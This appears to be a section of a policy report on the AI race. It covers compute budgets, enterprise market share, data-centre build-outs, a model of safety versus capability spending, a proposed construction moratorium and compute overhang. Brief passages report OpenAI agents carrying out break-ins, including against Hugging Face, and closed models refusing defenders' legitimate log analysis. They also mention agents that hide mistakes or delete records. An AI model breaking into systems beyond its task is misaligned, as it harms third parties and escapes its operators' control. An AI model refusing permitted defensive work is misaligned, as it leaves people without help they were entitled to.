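| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full year | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
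| MiniMax | January to September | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The larger share doesn't make up for the smaller total. Anthropic spent about eleven times as much as Z.ai on computing power for research, based on Z.ai's rate of spending in the first half of the year. Lambert's point helps explain how Chinese developers stay close with so few chips, but it doesn't mean that American developers would do more research if they had fewer customers.

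OpenAI's computing power for research grew in 2025 even though customers took a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. About half of its computing power went to research in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024. But even if OpenAI had used every chip for research at the end of 2024, half of 1.7 million would be more than twice as many. Total capacity grew this much partly because investors expected the customers to come.

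Serving customers may be taking a smaller share of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI's figures imply that the share was 40% in 2025. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which is 27% of the $8.9 billion total reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The two calculations may define the costs differently, so the fall could be smaller than it looks, but there is no sign in these figures that customers were crowding out research.

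That might change if chips become scarcer. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that computing power fell short of demand despite record spending. Epoch AI roughly estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. If both trends continued, developers would have to raise prices, turn customers away or take chips from their researchers. Yet the average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell by 21% in one month during the autumn. Customers may have been moving to cheaper models, but a severe shortage should have raised prices.

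Developers also can't freely move all these chips from serving customers to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers and share the revenue with the developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may have no control over the chips used for this. A business that uses Claude through Amazon may therefore add to Anthropic's research budget without using chips that Anthropic's researchers could have used.

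### Why a short lead can win lasting customers

A developer's gain from being first depends on whether its customers stay when a rival catches up. A mid-2025 Menlo survey, summarised in the National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, found that only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. But OpenAI's market share had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%.

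Market growth can explain how a supplier loses half its share when so few customers leave. Business spending on models rose from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion in mid-2025, so developers were competing mainly for new spending. A supplier that started with half of the $3.5 billion, kept all of it and won no new business would have ended with 21% of the market.

PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts. If so, a developer that has the best model when a business chooses a supplier can keep that customer long after losing the lead. This would increase the value of a head start (κ in Gan's model) while many businesses are choosing for the first time. Once most have chosen, being first would win fewer customers, and developers would gain less by rushing.

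Customers can also spend less on a weak model without dropping its supplier. Many businesses use several suppliers and pay for what they use, so they can move work from one to another in an afternoon. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, probably because people disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Price matters too. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic's reluctance to give discounts gave OpenAI a chance to offer better terms.

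Business spending on model APIs is going to fewer suppliers. In Menlo's figures, Anthropic had 55% of it in 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Their combined share was 95%, up from 88% a year earlier. Which supplier leads depends on the survey. An earlier one by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) found that OpenAI had about 56% of what large companies spent. Among 162 companies that named their main platform for building AI agents, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and only 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

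These surveys measure different things, but none suggests that business revenue can support many developers. Open models help more developers get close to the frontier, but only a few earn enough from business customers to stay there. A developer with another source of money can still enter the market. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points from September, and Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

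### When organisations run models themselves

Open models accounted for 19% of business usage in Menlo's 2026 figures but only 4% of spending. If both percentages describe the same market, businesses pay more than five times as much per unit for closed models as for open ones, though Menlo may not count everything that companies spend on their own servers. If all the open usage had gone to closed models at closed-model prices, closed developers would have earned up to 23% more. Their actual loss is smaller because many businesses would have used less AI at the higher price.

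An organisation that runs a model on its own machines leaves the developer's chips free for training and has less reason to care which developer is ahead. Once a hospital has a model that summarises its records well, it can use the same one for years, so no developer earns more from the hospital by releasing a better model a month before its rivals. This is the clearest case of business use that doesn't feed the race, but it accounts for only 4% of spending, and companies with harder work still pay for frontier models.

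### What the July 2026 letter claims

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter that Nvidia and Microsoft signed, argues that open weights strengthen competition, give customers more control and spread AI through the economy. More than 200 organisations signed within a week of its release on 24 July.

Their claim about competition is the most relevant to the race. They write that when many organisations can build on advanced models, model developers, cloud companies and chipmakers all face more rivals, and costs fall. They want the government to help startups get computing power and to keep "the frontier plural". Bostrom worried about having more contenders near the front. The signatories count faster innovation as a benefit and don't discuss whether it would leave developers less time for testing.

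If the claim about control is right, open models could calm the race, although the signatories don't make that argument. A business that has the weights can adapt the model, keep its data private and change hosting companies without the developer's permission. If this made it easy to switch developers, a developer with a short lead would win fewer lasting customers, so being first would be worth less.

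Business use of AI affects the race only indirectly. The signatories want businesses to use frontier models for the hardest problems and cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. Frontier developers would then lose income from routine work, with the effects on margins that Ball and Lambert describe. If a factory starts using an open model for work it would never have paid a frontier developer to do, that has no effect on the race.

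The letter also argues that open models are safer because outsiders can find and fix their faults, while a few closed models would be single points of failure. This may be true of models already released, but it has little bearing on how carefully a developer tests its next model when a rival is close behind.

Many signatories, including AMD, Intel, Amazon and CoreWeave, sell chips or computing power and so gain from cheap models, as Nvidia does. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which also signed, invest in startups that need models to build on. Lambert's Interconnects signed too. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, but they gave up little by signing because the letter includes no request that companies release their own best work.

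### A race to adopt AI

The signatories write that the country's AI leadership will depend on whether AI "diffuses into every sector", not on a single frontier model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made the best-known scholarly case for this idea in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries have gained lasting economic advantage from general-purpose technologies such as electricity mainly by spreading them across many industries, and less by inventing them first or dominating the new industries that make them.

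A frontier lead might matter less than it seems, as a hypothetical example shows. One country's model raises productivity by 10% wherever firms use it, but only 20% of the economy uses it, so the whole economy gains 2%. Another country has an older model that raises productivity by 8%, and 60% of its economy uses it, for a gain of 4.8%. Even if the first country improved its model enough to raise productivity by 15%, its economy would gain only 3%. A government that accepted this reasoning would spend money on training workers and worry less about being six months behind.

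So far, governments seem to be adding an adoption race to the frontier race. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in 2025 that America must win both an innovation race and a diffusion race. Munga writes that Presidents Trump and Xi still concentrated on the frontier when they discussed AI in September and November 2026. In Interconnects, Lambert says that China's economic planners favour wide adoption because they expect profits to follow. But he thinks most Chinese developers mainly want to build the best model they can, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

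A race for adoption rewards different things from a race for capability. Munga describes Sunflower, a Ugandan model for local languages. Its makers built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3, then used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run, and could work on phones and handle speech. Neither was the world's most capable model. Alibaba and Google can compete for such users without cutting safety tests on their largest models, but they still compete to build the most capable models too.

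AI may also differ from electricity in being able to improve itself, which would weaken Ding's argument. Anthropic's business plan, as Mowshowitz reads its filing for investors, depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If Anthropic is right, a developer could turn a small lead into a large one without waiting for factories and hospitals to adopt AI. Developers will race even if this belief is wrong, as long as Anthropic's rivals share it.

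Adoption could still make a slowdown easier to afford. You and Bye expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, because many businesses have yet to adopt existing models. Developers could rely on that growth if they all slowed down together, but one that slowed down alone would lose the new customers to whoever had the better model.

### Do customers and recruits reward care?

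Amodei thinks market forces can also make developers more careful. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one developer adopts a responsible practice and gains from it, which gives the others a reason to copy it. When recruits tell Amodei they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says something similar "sometimes" happens with customers.

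The claim about recruits is plausible. Skilled researchers are scarce, and the employees who signed the July request for tools to pace AI evidently care about safety. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, which gives no figures or examples of what a rival changed. Knowing when each developer adopted a practice, and whether it had just lost recruits over it, would help test the claim. In one case he describes, Anthropic gave outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and a White House accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Government advice may spread that practice as much as competition for recruits does.

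In a Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), 46% of organisations named security and safety as a reason for changing models, slightly more than the 44% who named price or the 42% who named performance. These organisations were probably thinking of leaked data or embarrassing output. A business is harmed if an AI agent deletes its records, but not if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital, so it has much less reason to pay for safeguards against such attacks.

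An agent that ignores instructions or hides its mistakes is bad for business, and the same faults in a much more capable model could cause its developer to lose control of it. Developers can therefore sell some of their safety work as reliability. Customers can't easily check the rest, such as how well a developer understands what happens inside its model or how long it tested a model before using it internally.

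The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave businesses an unusually clear reason to punish a developer. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the following months, and in October spending on OpenAI's tokens by businesses that use Ramp grew by 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. OpenAI might have grown faster without the break-ins, and customers were not using the models involved. But if customers did spend less on OpenAI because of the break-ins, a good new model brought in enough spending to hide the effect.

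Developers can also lose customers by being cautious. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to read the logs because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking. The staff used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for Reflection, which signed the July letter, uses this example to argue for open models in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). It still shows a developer losing a user because of a precaution. Better safeguards could distinguish defenders from attackers, but a developer in a hurry might find it easier to weaken its existing ones.

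Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. Those decisions are evidence that the company is willing to lose business for the sake of caution, and that customers don't reward caution enough to make up for the loss, at least at first. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, which came out weeks before the company announced a delay to its next training run, as playing down its willingness to accept such losses. Anthropic's managers apparently didn't expect investors to see caution as a way to win customers.

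## Does building more data centres at home speed the race?

A developer can turn revenue into computing power only if somebody builds a data centre to hold the chips. Many governments want data centres built in their own countries, while a growing campaign in the United States aims to stop construction. Both often treat a new site as part of the race between AI developers.

### How a build-out could speed the race

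More data centres mean more computing power for sale, which lowers its price or at least slows the rise. A developer can then run more experiments for the same money. Larger sites also allow larger training runs, because the chips that train a model constantly exchange results and work best close together. Fast building in one country may also alarm its rivals into building more. If the United States and China both doubled their computing power, both could train stronger models and the frontier would advance faster, but neither country would gain on the other.

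The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Meta's Prometheus held the record in late May 2026, with the equivalent of 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites were running or under construction in July, three of them in China.

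The largest known training runs have grown more slowly than the largest data centres. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 500 septillion calculations (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros). The largest known run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, used about 940 septillion, according to Our World in Data. The record therefore less than doubled in fourteen months, while the largest data centre grew 2.5-fold in the eleven months to May. Developers may be using the new machines mostly to serve customers and run experiments. They may also have done larger runs in private, since about half of the notable models in the data, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate of training calculations.

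Newer chips have also improved more at running models than at raw calculation. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A new data centre may therefore do more to spread the use of AI than expected from its computing power alone.

Rivals do not appear to have matched the American build-out so far. About 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. Export controls keep China from buying the best chips, so these shares don't show how much it would have built without them.

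### Why governments want the machines at home

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan made infrastructure one of its three pillars and called for faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power supply. It argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economically and militarily. Influential advisers have kept pressing for growth without limits, partly to stay ahead of China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

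*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) makes a similar case for democracies in general. It argues that the countries that host data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it, and that a race led by authoritarian states would be more likely to end in a catastrophic accident because such governments suppress dissent and hide failures. This is a reason to care who leads, but it doesn't show that faster building makes the leader safer. If rivals also build faster in response, a democracy may end up with the same lead and less time to test.

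Their financial model suggests that governments influence the build-out mainly through delay. Chips and other computing equipment cost about the same everywhere and account for most of the investment, so cheap land or labour makes little difference. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, over 5% of its value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it less than the delay, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost about 60% as much as the delay. Permits and grid connections may therefore matter more than subsidies, whether a government wants more data centres or fewer. With a one-year delay, the United States falls from the top of their ranking to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Finland, Canada and India.

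### Who uses a national data centre

Governments often describe their plans as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that the country itself controls. A data centre on national soil doesn't guarantee that control. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities that take place in a country from those that its companies carry out anywhere. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, and its companies hold one position. Hosting an activity doesn't by itself give a government control over it, and neither does being home to the company that carries it out.

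A rough calculation shows which sites could train a frontier model. An H100 can do about a quadrillion calculations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed in training, GPT-6 Astra's run would take about 27 million chip-days. The table divides this by the size of each of four sites in Epoch AI's data to estimate how many days the run would take there.

| Site | Owner and user | H100 equivalents | Time to repeat Astra's training |
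|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 690,000 (March 2026) | 6 weeks |
| Stargate UAE | G42, for OpenAI | 250,000 (projected for December 2026) | 16 weeks |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba, for itself | 130,000 (January 2026) | 30 weeks |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale, for Microsoft | 32,000 (April 2026) | 2 years 4 months |

The UAE's site would be large enough to train a frontier model, but its user is OpenAI, so it gives an existing contender more chips rather than creating a new contender. A developer may even rent its machines to a rival. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, once the largest AI data centre in the world, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Unless a government reserves a site for someone else, the machines there are likely to go to whoever can pay most, usually a developer already near the front.

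A developer also needs computing power for more than the final training run. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that countries can use it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. CNAS recommends that the United States keep the most capable sites under its own control and supply its partners with "subfrontier" computing power. Under that policy, partner countries could run AI but would not become contenders in the race.

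Europe might try to build its own contender. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* concludes that mid-sized economies probably can't develop frontier AI independently, but could do it together. According to the Paris Peace Forum's summary, the European Union's existing and planned AI computing centres amount to more than €20 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the European total would cover one leading developer's computing bill for little more than half a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's major reported AI data centres together have less computing power than New Carlisle.

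The summary also mentions DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier at much lower cost. These examples are a fair reply to a simple comparison of budgets, but DeepSeek's successors were still months behind in 2026. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht calls the debate about sovereign frontier AI unserious and Europe's subsidies massively underfunded, but still thinks other countries may eventually have no choice but to try to build it. If a group of them did so with enough money, the race would have another contender with its own chips, as in Gan's model.

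### When cheaper computing power makes AI less safe

Even if no new developer enters, a build-out could change how careful the existing ones are. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. An amount Xₚ spent on performance produces

p = B × Xₚ^β,

and an amount Xₛ spent on safety produces

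s = A × Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ.

Here, s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The numbers α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, while A and B measure how productive the developer is. The key number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 0, a strong model is no harder to make safe than a weak one. Developers with higher performance are more likely to win the race, but all of them lose if there is a disaster.

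Suppose computing power becomes cheaper and developers buy c times as much for both purposes. Putting the first equation into the second shows that s changes by a factor of

c^(α − θβ).

In Jensen and colleagues' illustration, α and β are both 0.5, so four times the computing power doubles performance. The table shows what happens to two developers that start with odds of 4 to 1 and buy four times as much of everything.

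| | Odds of no disaster, each developer | Chance of no disaster, each developer | Chance that neither causes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 4 to 1 | 80% | 64% |
| After, θ = 0.5 | 5.7 to 1 | 85% | 72% |
| After, θ = 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 64% |
| After, θ = 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 44% |

At θ = 2, the extra safety work alone would double the odds, but performance has also doubled, which divides them by four, so they fall by half. At θ = 0.5, doubling performance divides the odds by only 1.4. The extra safety work more than offsets this, so the odds rise.

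In general, a higher price for computing power makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. The example assumes that developers divide their computing power the same way at any price, but in the full model they can change the division when the price changes. Jensen and colleagues checked the rule by solving many cases on a computer but did not prove it.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues mention research from 2022 in which language models trained to be helpful and harmless improved at a similar rate as they grew. They also suggest that θ is low where customers demand safety, as with self-driving cars, which nobody would buy if they often crashed. If so, θ could be low for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes files, and much higher for dangers they can't see. Cheap computing power might then make AI products more reliable while making the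 worst accidents more likely.

The model also assumes a fixed number of developers, so it leaves out newcomers that can afford to compete only when computing power is cheap. This matters if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that extra resources improve safety only when there are few firms.

### Subsidising only one developer

A government may prefer to help one national company. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can win easily and spend heavily on safety. The subsidy might fail if developers want powerful AI as soon as possible for its own sake, because the winner would still have a reason to hurry.

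A small subsidy can do harm even when it goes to the more careful developer. In an invented example, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and Alder is slightly more careful than Birch. Each has a 50% chance of winning. Alder's model would be safe with 90% probability and Birch's with 80%, so the overall chance of a safe outcome is 85%. A subsidy raises Alder's chance of winning to 60%. Birch cuts its safety work to keep up, and its model would now be safe with only 65% probability. The overall chance becomes

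0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 65% = 80%.

If the subsidy were so large that Alder won 95% of the time and could make its model 97% safe, the chance of avoiding a disaster would be at least 92%, even if Birch's model were certain to cause one.

The reason a developer is careful also matters. If its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful developer is better as long as only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the careful developer simply expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising the less careful one is often safer. The less careful developer feels less pressure once it is ahead, and the careful one cuts fewer corners when it falls behind.

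When θ is high, meaning that greater capability makes safety much harder, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping the less productive one, but a modest subsidy to any developer is worse than none. Many sovereign AI plans would help a national developer that is behind. With a high θ, that is one of the worse ways to spend the money, at least for preventing accidents. A government that fears dependence on foreign companies may still think such a plan worthwhile.

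### What the moratorium bill would do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop the build-out, and in March 2026 they announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would count a site as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site would also count if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid.

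Nobody could start, continue or upgrade such a site until Congress passed new laws. These would have to ensure that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, and that workers share in the gains from AI and don't lose their jobs to it. Data centres built afterwards could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to provide union jobs, and local communities could reject them. The laws would also have to state that they end the moratorium. Congress could take years to agree on all this, or might never agree.

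*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says the bill will also "stop a global race" by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Hardly any country would have such laws at first, so the ban would cover allies as well as China.

The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance when the senator introduced it (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). Its prospects have improved somewhat since then. In June, a release from Ocasio-Cortez's House office listed nine cosponsors (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, and on 17 November a group of current and incoming members called on Congress to pass the bill (Times Republican, 2026, *Some US House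 Dems urge a national moratorium*). But the bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration favours more data centres, could also veto it.

### Would a construction freeze slow the frontier?

The bill doesn't limit what companies do with the chips they already have. A developer that uses half its computing power for research, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, could raise that share to 90% and so have 1.8 times as much for research. With total computing power growing 2.6-fold a year, that would replace about seven months of normal growth. But the developer would lose four fifths of the computing power that serves its customers, and probably much of the income and investment that pays for research. Reassigning chips would therefore delay and reduce the effect of a freeze, but could not cancel it for long.

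A freeze would also make computing power scarcer and more expensive. In Jensen and colleagues' model, that improves safety only if θ is high enough. The freeze might reduce the number of contenders, because a startup could no longer build a data centre. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A freeze would probably strengthen their position.

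Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the campaign group Public Knowledge, raises a different objection in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. AI made up only about a quarter of data centre work in 2025. Many ordinary sites, which handle things like banking and video streaming, use more than 20 megawatts and have racks that draw as much power as those used for AI, so the bill would stop some of them too. With a narrower definition, a company could build a site for ordinary business and later use it to train AI. But if the aim is to slow frontier AI, the bill would also freeze a lot of unrelated construction.

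### If other countries keep building

Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, called the moratorium "China First", according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026). China has acquired about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022. If the American total stopped growing and China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in a little over two years. If the export ban and the limits of Chinese chipmaking held China's growth to 1.5-fold a year, catching up would take almost five years.

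Chinese developers might take the lead before that, since they are only months behind. But distillation would help them less if American models stopped improving.

Purser thinks construction would move abroad, as it did after Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. By early 2026, one site at Nusajaya in Malaysia, just across the strait from Singapore, had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's data. But most of that capacity arrived years after Singapore lifted its pause, so cheap land and power may explain it better than the pause does. Singapore also couldn't stop its neighbours from buying chips, whereas the American bill is meant to restrict foreign purchases.

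Purser replies that such a ban would use America's influence over chips to pursue the wrong goals. A foreign government would have to adopt rules on wages and electricity prices as well as AI safety, and countries that refused would have more reason to make their own chips. A ban tied only to safety rules would be easier for other governments to accept.

Asked about China, Sanders said that "in a sane world" American and Chinese leaders would sit down and work together, Fox News reports. Sanders's office also cites Hassabis's and Amodei's conditional support for a pause, but under the bill the United States would stop first. Stopping first could still help negotiations by showing China that America is willing to give something up, or it could weaken them, because China would have less to gain from an agreement once the United States had stopped.

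A reader of Purser's essay defends the bill as a way to build a coalition, because people who worry about electricity bills or jobs might start taking the larger dangers of AI seriously if the same campaign addressed both. Purser fears that AI safety could instead become a left-wing cause just when it needs support from both parties. If the reader is right, the bill could help even if it never passes. One of its conditions, federal review of AI products before release, would influence developers' caution more directly than a freeze on data centre construction would, and Congress could pass it separately.

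### Does steady building prevent a later jump?

Some people who worry about AI still oppose a pause because they expect it to create an overhang of unused chips. Once the pause ended, developers might make several years of progress within months, leaving safety researchers and governments less time to react than if progress had been steady.

OpenAI brought this argument to prominence in February 2023, in a statement about planning for AGI. Altman wrote that it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then develop slowly, partly because there would be less of an overhang in computing power. A month earlier, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, had used similar reasoning about the unused capabilities of existing models. He had helped to develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which critics blamed for speeding up the industry. He replied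 that without it, people would have underestimated what existing models could do, and progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt.

Both arguments support using chips and models as they become available, but not building more chips, which would only increase the overhang if a pause ever came. OpenAI now uses a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that had the equivalent of 510,000 H100s in May 2026. If a serious accident led governments to halt training, those chips would be part of the overhang.

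The size of the jump depends on whether developers stop only training or chip production and data centre construction stop too. If training stopped for two years while computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, developers would have 6.8 times as much when they resumed. That would bring them back to where they would have been without the pause, but all at once. If nobody built chips or data centres during the pause, they would resume with the same amount as before. Later in 2023, Christiano wrote that a world united on reducing catastrophic risk could benefit from a long global pause that also halted production of some computing hardware.

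Sanders's bill would let developers keep training but stop them from adding machines, which is almost the reverse of a training pause. Developers would already be using the available chips, so few would be idle and able to cause a jump. Companies could still stockpile new chips and arrange power supplies for when the moratorium ended. But the bill would also ban most exports, so chipmakers would have few customers and little reason to keep producing at full speed.

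### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases in which a steady trend in technological progress stopped for some outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then caught up quickly because an important input had kept improving. Heninger examined several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and a collection of 21 case studies. Heninger also looked at technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

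The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the war and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a car broke the record using a jet engine, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very fast for two years, almost reaching the earlier trend, before progress stopped again. Few people were spending much money on record-breaking cars. In a more important field, engineers might have adopted jet engines sooner and avoided the jump.

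Other apparent matches failed. Progress in fibre-optic cables paused and then caught up, but the pause came about because the next generation needed three improvements at once. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. The United States did ban alcohol in 1920 and repeal the ban in 1933. Manufacturing improved in those years, so alcohol might have become much cheaper to make. Heninger found no price data for the period, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

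Heninger concluded that an overhang in AI is possible but shouldn't be the default expectation. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, and investors and skilled staff move to other fields. A pause may also reduce demand for inputs such as chips. A pause in record-breaking made no difference to jet engine makers because racing cars were a tiny part of their market, but AI is a large part of the market for advanced chips, so a pause could slow progress in chips too.

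This reason has weakened since 2023 because demand for running existing models is outgrowing supply, as Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* If governments halted only the training of new models, businesses would still want more chips for the models they already use. Data centres would keep growing, and their owners could switch many of the machines to training when the pause ended. Growing business use therefore makes a later jump more likely.

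The historical evidence is also weaker than the hundreds of graphs make it seem. Outside events rarely stop a technology while its main input keeps improving, so the lack of clear examples could just mean that the conditions for an overhang are rare. Governments that halted AI training would be creating those conditions deliberately.

Governments could also end a pause in stages. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar the following year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some of these have since been relaxed, but Heninger notes that the rules are still stricter than before the halt. If governments ended a training pause by raising a limit on the size of training runs every few months, developers could not immediately use all the new chips they had accumulated.

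## Does a lead over rivals make restraint possible?

Some people who want AI developers to be more careful still support building data centres at home and keeping advanced chips out of China. They reason that a country with a secure lead can use part of it for safety work and still finish first. This works only if the United States keeps its lead, its developers use that lead to be more careful, and China does not speed up in response.

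### How a lead could buy time

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would dominate the United States if it slowed down. He called the plan to use a lead this way his best guess and said it might be futile.

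A country can get ahead by moving faster or by holding its rival back. Amodei expected the United States to need to speed up somewhat, but warned that the faster it moves, the less time it has to be careful. He preferred export controls, which stop companies from selling China the best AI chips and the machines for making them, because they widen the American lead without speeding up American development. By this reasoning, building data centres at home helps the United States stay ahead, but also helps American developers reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

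Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the better one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects that companies in such a close race would release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind.

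But nobody slows down in the better future either. American developers release far more capable models in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and the lead keeps growing. Anthropic writes that this gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. It doesn't say that American developers would let the lead shrink to be careful.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though not for a halt to training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that researchers can learn much more from current models. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would greatly reduce the risk. His plan is to put outside evaluators inside every leading company, then have companies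 in democracies agree on limits, and finally coordinate with China.

### How many months a lead can buy

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the September essay's claim that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over China. If American developers were nine months ahead and both countries were progressing at the same speed, a nine-month American pause would let China draw level. If the Americans instead continued at half speed, China would draw level after eighteen months, in which the Americans would have done nine months' worth of work. Either way, they would gain nine months for safety and lose their entire lead.

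In November, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if they used that whole lead for safety work, they would gain at most one year of the "year or two" he had asked for in September. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough, but only if the United States were willing to end up level with China, the outcome Anthropic most wants to avoid. If the United States insisted on staying a year ahead, it could use at most 12 months of that lead for safety work.

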